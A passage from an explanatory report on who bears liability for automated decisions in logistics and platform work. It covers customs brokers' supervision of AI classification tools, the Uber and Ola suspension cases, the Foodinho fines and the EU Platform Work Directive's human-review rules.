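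The amendment covers carriers but not brokers, so it does not make a broker liable for stolen cargo. In *Aspen v. Landstar*, an earlier appeals court case that the Supreme Court cited in *Montgomery*, a broker had handed a load to a thief posing as a legitimate carrier. The appeals court held that federal law blocked the negligence claim. The Supreme Court has since rejected that court's narrow reading of the safety exception, but the Supreme Court's reasoning concerned unsafe trucks, and a theft may have nothing to do with road safety. Shippers would be wise to have a contract that makes the broker pay if a booking agent gives their load to an impostor.

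### Tariff codes and licensed customs brokers

Customs brokers are unusual among logistics reviewers because the law directly regulates how they supervise their business. To get a license, an individual must score at least 75 percent on a government exam. A licensed broker must exercise "responsible supervision and control" over the business. The eCFR's *Customs Brokers* defines this as the supervision needed to handle customs business properly, which includes ensuring that employees provide substantially the same quality of service required of the broker. A broker is strictly responsible for what its authorized employees do within their jobs.

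CustomsMobile's *Responsible supervision and control* lists factors that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can consider when it judges a broker's supervision. They include staff training, the volume of business, the share of filings that CBP rejects, the number of licensed brokers available to answer questions, and how often a licensed broker audits employees' work. None mentions AI, but most would suit it because they concern how the whole operation performs.

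An audit can work well here because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose an agent files 5,000 entries a week and uses the same wrong code for one product in 50 of them. A licensed broker who checks 100 entries at random has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 50. Once the broker notices the mistake, the others are easy to find and correct. The broker could do better by checking one entry for each product.

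In a ruling dated January 16, 2026, CBP considered an AI tool offered by an unlicensed company whose foreign online platform connected importers with customs brokers. Importers typed in a product's name, material and use, and the tool suggested tariff codes. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP clarifies limits for importer services tech platforms* (2026), CBP allowed suggestions of up to six digits, as long as they gave only general information. It ruled that suggesting eight or ten digits to customers who had hired a broker through the platform requires a license, because it amounts to directing how they should fill in the entry.

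The dividing line makes sense because countries share the first six digits of the code, while US duty rates depend on the eighth. CBP also objected to a tool that scanned shipping documents and filled in part of the entry. Its objection was again that an unlicensed company was preparing a customs filing, whether or not the tool was accurate.

The ruling does not decide how far a licensed broker may rely on AI. TariffLens' *AI in Customs Brokerage* quotes a CBP statement that a broker relying "solely on AI output" for classification is likely not exercising responsible supervision and control. TariffLens sells classification software and gives no date or source document for the statement, so the quote is weaker evidence than the ruling. But the statement fits the regulations, which would make little sense if they required a broker to supervise a trainee but not software.

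The importer bears most of the financial risk. If software suggests a code with a 2.5 percent duty for $100,000 of car parts and the correct rate is 25 percent, the importer owes another $22,500. If the importer was negligent, CBP can add a penalty of up to twice the unpaid duty, or $45,000. Giving a licensed broker complete information and following the broker's advice helps an importer show reasonable care. Copying a code from an unlicensed website probably helps much less. The importer may try to recover its loss from the broker, but brokers' contracts often cap the broker's liability for each entry.

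A licensed broker who fails to supervise properly can lose their license and livelihood, a risk few dispatchers or claims adjusters face. This gives the broker a strong reason to check the software. But if a large firm gave one license holder more entries than anyone could supervise, that broker could become one of Elish's moral crumple zones. The rules partly guard against this by requiring firms to employ enough licensed brokers for the work.

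### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

Automated decisions often harm drivers and couriers directly, because someone whose account is suspended can't earn anything. The leading European cases come from ride-hailing, but delivery platforms suspend couriers in much the same way.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It argued that the software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees on its risk team investigated before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

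The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees had the necessary qualifications and had really examined the drivers' cases, and concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though people had taken part in them.

The court effectively expected Uber to prove what its reviewers had done. The missing record hurt the company in Amsterdam, whereas in the American insurance cases it mostly hurts the patient. A platform that wants to avoid Uber's result should be able to show which trips the reviewer examined, what the driver said in reply, and how often reviewers reject the software's flags. A faulty phone might report a car jumping across a city, which software could wrongly flag as an attempt to fake a trip, and a reviewer who asks the driver about it might discover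 the error.

The judgments also required both companies to explain more of their automated decisions, including how Ola calculated drivers' fraud scores. The court largely rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information. But the drivers were mainly suing for information, which doesn't compensate them for lost earnings.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated suspensions. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation covered Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. Software could suspend a driver for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have reviewed these decisions first. *Dutch regulator fines Uber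 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

If Verdier's view survives the appeal, it will be risky for platforms to suspend drivers automatically and review only the cases where someone complains. They would need to review each suspension before it takes effect, and after the 2023 judgments they would also need evidence that the review was real.

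### Foodinho's scores and automatic messages

A platform can take away much of a courier's work without suspending them. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, scored its couriers partly on customers' ratings and let those with high scores book shifts earlier. A courier with a low score might find only the quiet hours left.

In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The authority found that the company had not properly explained its automated system to riders, had not ensured that the system's results were accurate and fair, and had no adequate procedure for riders to reach a person and contest a decision.

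The authority fined the company another €5 million in 2024. That investigation followed the death of a young rider in a road accident while he was making deliveries. After his death, the company sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The authority again found problems with how riders could challenge automated decisions, ordered the company to provide human intervention, and banned its use of facial recognition to check riders' identities.

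The first fine came to about €140 for each of the roughly 19,000 riders affected, and the second came to about the same for each of 35,000. The authority found similar faults three years apart, which suggests that fines of this size did not make human review a priority.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 Bologna ruling against Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A reviewer who asked about the absence could have told a sick rider from an unreliable one. In 2026, a Milan court placed the Italian businesses of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labor exploitation.

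### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who work through digital platforms more specific rights than the GDPR does. Its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees. The directive does not cover a truck driver with an ordinary job at a haulage company.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

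The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, a protection that few laws on human review include.

At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. This could reveal a pattern that no single review would show, such as a fraud model that mostly flags riders with old phones.

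Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that all but four missed it. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists with the other three.

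A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet sue a platform simply for letting software suspend the courier's account in breach of the directive. The GDPR still applies, but the courier would have to argue about whether the decision was solely automated and whether an exception allowed it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. In 2025, it fined Germany €34 million for adopting whistleblower protection rules late.

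### Shippers, workers and bystanders

The table shows who suffers the loss first, who may have to pay for it, and what human review changes.

| Automated decision | Who suffers first | Who may have to pay | Effect of human review on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring an unsafe carrier | Member of the public | Carrier, and the broker if negligent | Can help to show reasonable care or its absence |
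| Choosing a route that spoils the cargo | Owner of the goods | Carrier, up to any agreed cap | Usually none |
| Using a tariff code that is too low | Importer | Importer, perhaps with a claim against the broker | Helps the importer and broker to show care |
| Suspending a courier in the EU | Courier | Platform | Can decide whether the suspension was lawful |

Owners of goods are in the best position to protect themselves because they can compare carriers, negotiate the liability cap and insure the cargo without knowing how the software works. Insurers may also put pressure on carriers whose AI agents choose bad routes by raising their premiums, without anyone proving that a particular decision was careless.

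An injured motorist cannot do any of this in advance. Montgomery's case dates from 2019, and seven years later he had won only the right to have a court consider whether C.H. Robinson was negligent. If a broker used an AI agent, the victim's lawyers would also have to find out which data it used, what it recommended and whether anyone reviewed the recommendation. The broker holds all of that evidence, and some of it may be lost before a court orders its release.

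A courier's loss is smaller but starts immediately. Someone who earns €70 a day, six days a week, would lose €840 during a two-week review, which may be their rent but is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stricter rules, and the survey relies on workers' own accounts, but even a much lower rate would mean that many people lose income because of mistakes.

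Collective complaints make small losses worth pursuing. The Dutch investigation of Uber began with a complaint filed in 2020 by a French human rights group for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The fine came six years later. Uber is contesting it, and the money would go to the Dutch state. Drivers who want compensation for the weeks without work still have to claim it separately.
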